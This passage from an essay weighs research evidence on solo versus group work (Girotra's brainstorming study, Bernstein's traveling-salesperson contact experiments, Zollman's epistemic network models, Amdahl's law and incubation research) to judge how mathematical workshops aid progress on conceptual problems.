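Groups whose members worked alone first produced more and better ideas. Part of the gain in the best ideas came from having more to choose from, since the best five of 28 are the top 18% and the best five of 12 are the top 42%. Nearly all of the advantage disappeared when the groups chose their favorites. The five ideas that the alone-first groups picked were rated no higher than their average idea. A second panel, of 88 potential customers, preferred the alone-first groups' choices, but by only a third of a point.

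The students' private rankings, made before any discussion, predicted the panels' ratings better than the groups' joint rankings did. A workshop could easily apply this finding by having everyone rate the proposed directions in writing before anyone argues for one.

Girotra and colleagues also found that ideas that built on the previous idea were no better, and by one measure were worse. But three judges decided whether an idea built on the previous one by checking whether the two shared a product type, activity and benefit. Two consecutive ideas for football boots would score highly even if the first had not inspired the second. This measure is a poor model of how mathematicians improve a lemma together.

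The main result needs some caution because it reversed between versions of the paper. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* reported on an earlier version, in which working together throughout "significantly outperforms" the alternative at producing the best ideas. The result therefore probably depends on details such as how researchers score ideas. The finding that people working alone produce more ideas is much more reliable, because many other experiments support it.

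### Contact now and then

Workshops usually alternate between talking and working apart. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested this pattern on the traveling salesperson problem, in which people looked for the shortest route through 25 cities. They worked in anonymous groups of three, and each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. Some could see their partners' latest routes in every round, some in every third round and some never.

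| Partners' routes visible | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every round | 33% | 21 |
| Every third round | 48% | 28 |
| Never | 44% | 31 |

People in constant contact copied one another and stopped exploring. They often came close to the best route, but then improved their route in only 3% of rounds, compared with 9% for people in occasional contact. In total isolation, the weaker members never learned from the stronger ones, and the average route was worse. People in occasional contact did as well on average as those in constant contact, and they found the best route at least as often as isolated people did (48% against 44%). That last difference could easily be chance, so the experiment supports breaks in contact more clearly than it supports contact itself.

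Even the leading member of a group gained from seeing worse routes after time working apart, because a poor route can include a good stretch that the leader has missed. In further trials, Bernstein and colleagues let people save their best route and reload it with one click. People explored less, since they had less reason to try other routes when they could always return to their best one, and all three kinds of group found the best possible route about 39% of the time. Something similar may happen when researchers come to a workshop with a project they don't intend to change, as McCarthy complained that the Dartmouth participants did.

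The ecologists' working groups follow this pattern over months instead of minutes, and an AIM workshop follows it within a day. Bernstein and colleagues expect the pattern to bring no benefit on problems that are too simple to need exploration, or so irregular that part of one good answer is useless in another. Some conceptual problems may be irregular in this way, since half of one definition seldom fits into another.

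### Agreeing too soon

A group in constant contact can also give up a good idea too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and have to decide whether a new one is better. They start out 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% sure that it is, and each tests the treatment they favor, so two of them test the new one.

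Suppose the new treatment is better but, by chance, both tests go slightly against it. Each disappointing result is two thirds as likely if the new treatment is better as if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds. The most confident researcher starts with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. After hearing both results, the researcher's odds are 0.86, a probability of 46%. All four researchers now favor the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the mistake is never corrected. If the most confident researcher had known only their own result, their odds would have been 1.29, or 56%, and the tests would have continued.

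Zollman then ran the model thousands of times on a computer. When each researcher heard only from two neighbors in a ring, the group settled on the better treatment more often, but much more slowly, than when everybody heard everything. In the full network, one run of unlucky results reached everyone at once, while in the ring somebody usually kept testing the better treatment.

The benefit of limiting contact depends on the problem being very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with different values and found that limiting contact helped only when there were few researchers, little data at a time and almost no difference between the options. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. The abstract of a preprint with the same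 title goes further and describes reduced contact as "a robustly poor recommendation".

Open conceptual problems arguably fall within that small range. Few people work on them, evidence arrives slowly, and rival approaches look about equally good for years. Minsky's turn away from neural networks at Dartmouth may be a real case of what Zollman describes. But the researchers in Zollman's model choose between two existing treatments. The model doesn't cover the main difficulty of a conceptual problem, which is that nobody has thought of the right option yet.

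In a later review, Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that in both models and experiments, variety consistently helps on hard problems and is of little use on easy ones. He adds that many predictions about whole communities remain untested. Limiting contact is only one way to keep variety. In some of the models, having researchers who start with unreasonably strong opinions works as well, so a stubborn workshop participant can be useful to the field.

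A single workshop is unlikely to cause this problem, because participants spend only five days together and have the rest of the year to disagree. The risk is higher in a small field whose members meet every month and read the same forum.

### Steps that can't overlap

Adding people does not speed up steps that must be done one after another. If such steps make up a fraction *s* of a task, and *n* people share the rest equally, they finish 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*) times as fast as one person. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to decide whether more processors are worth buying.

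| Illustrative share of work that must be in sequence | 3 people | 28 people | Any number of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.7 times faster | 11.9 times | 20 times |
| 30% | 1.9 times | 3.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 70% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

If 70% of a job has to be done in sequence, and one person would take ten weeks to do it, 28 people would take just over seven weeks and use about 200 person-weeks. Less of the work had to be done in sequence in the Lean workshop on algebraic geometry than in the development of logical induction, where Garrabrant had to see one method fail before he knew what the next one needed. Ten more people in the first month would not have helped him reach the last step much sooner.

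The formula overstates the benefit of working in a group because it leaves out the time people spend explaining things to one another, which grows with the group. But it also underestimates groups by assuming that every sequential step takes a fixed time, when a colleague who already knows the answer can shorten a step from a month to a minute. Jessica Taylor helped Garrabrant in this way on the day he had his main idea.

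Taking time away from a problem may be one of the steps in solving it that people have to do for themselves. In 2009 Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined the results of many experiments in which people set a problem aside and came back to it. On average the break helped, and it helped more when people had worked longer on the problem beforehand. It helped less when they did demanding work during the break. It also helped more on tasks that call for many ideas than on puzzles with one hidden trick.

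If breaks do the same for research, a five-day workshop is limited because it offers only four nights and perhaps a free afternoon, and organizers tend to fill the gaps with talks, which are demanding. The finding about preparation is more encouraging, since a workshop can serve as the long spell of work before the break, and the idea may arrive weeks later at home. In that case, people who go straight from the workshop to a heavy teaching load would lose some of the benefit.

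### From fifteen minutes to several years

The brainstorming result is the best established of these findings, having been repeated in experiments for decades, but the effect probably won't be the same size in a workshop. Diehl and Stroebe's schoolboys had voiced over 90% of their ideas within 10 to 12 minutes, so their groups were falling behind on a task that was nearly finished. A group with five days has time to say everything it thinks of. Interruption is the more lasting problem, because a mathematician holding six conditions in mind loses more by having to listen than a student listing ways to reduce unemployment.

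Laboratory experiments probably understate how much groups gain from combining knowledge. The members are usually students from the same university, who know much the same things, and a session of a few minutes is too short for one specialist to teach another a technique. Experts who spend a week together should gain more from combining what they know.

Groups beat their best members on puzzles where players learn at once whether they are right, but open conceptual problems lack that immediate feedback. People choosing between definitions are more like the students who couldn't recognize their own best product ideas, except that the students had a panel of judges to show them later which ideas were good.

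No experiment of this kind covers the slow learning that makes sustained solo work productive. A student can't become an expert on the traveling salesperson problem in a quarter of an hour, so these experiments never test the case in which one person's weekly chance of success rises from 1% to 4%. Experiments also keep people in the room until the time is up, whereas a researcher working alone can quit. In the first illustration, one mathematician with a 2% chance of success each week had a 43% chance of solving the problem within 28 weeks. If the same mathematician also has a 5% chance of giving up at the end of each week, the figure falls to 25%. Colleagues could make up much of the difference by keeping someone at work on the problem, even if they never contributed an idea.
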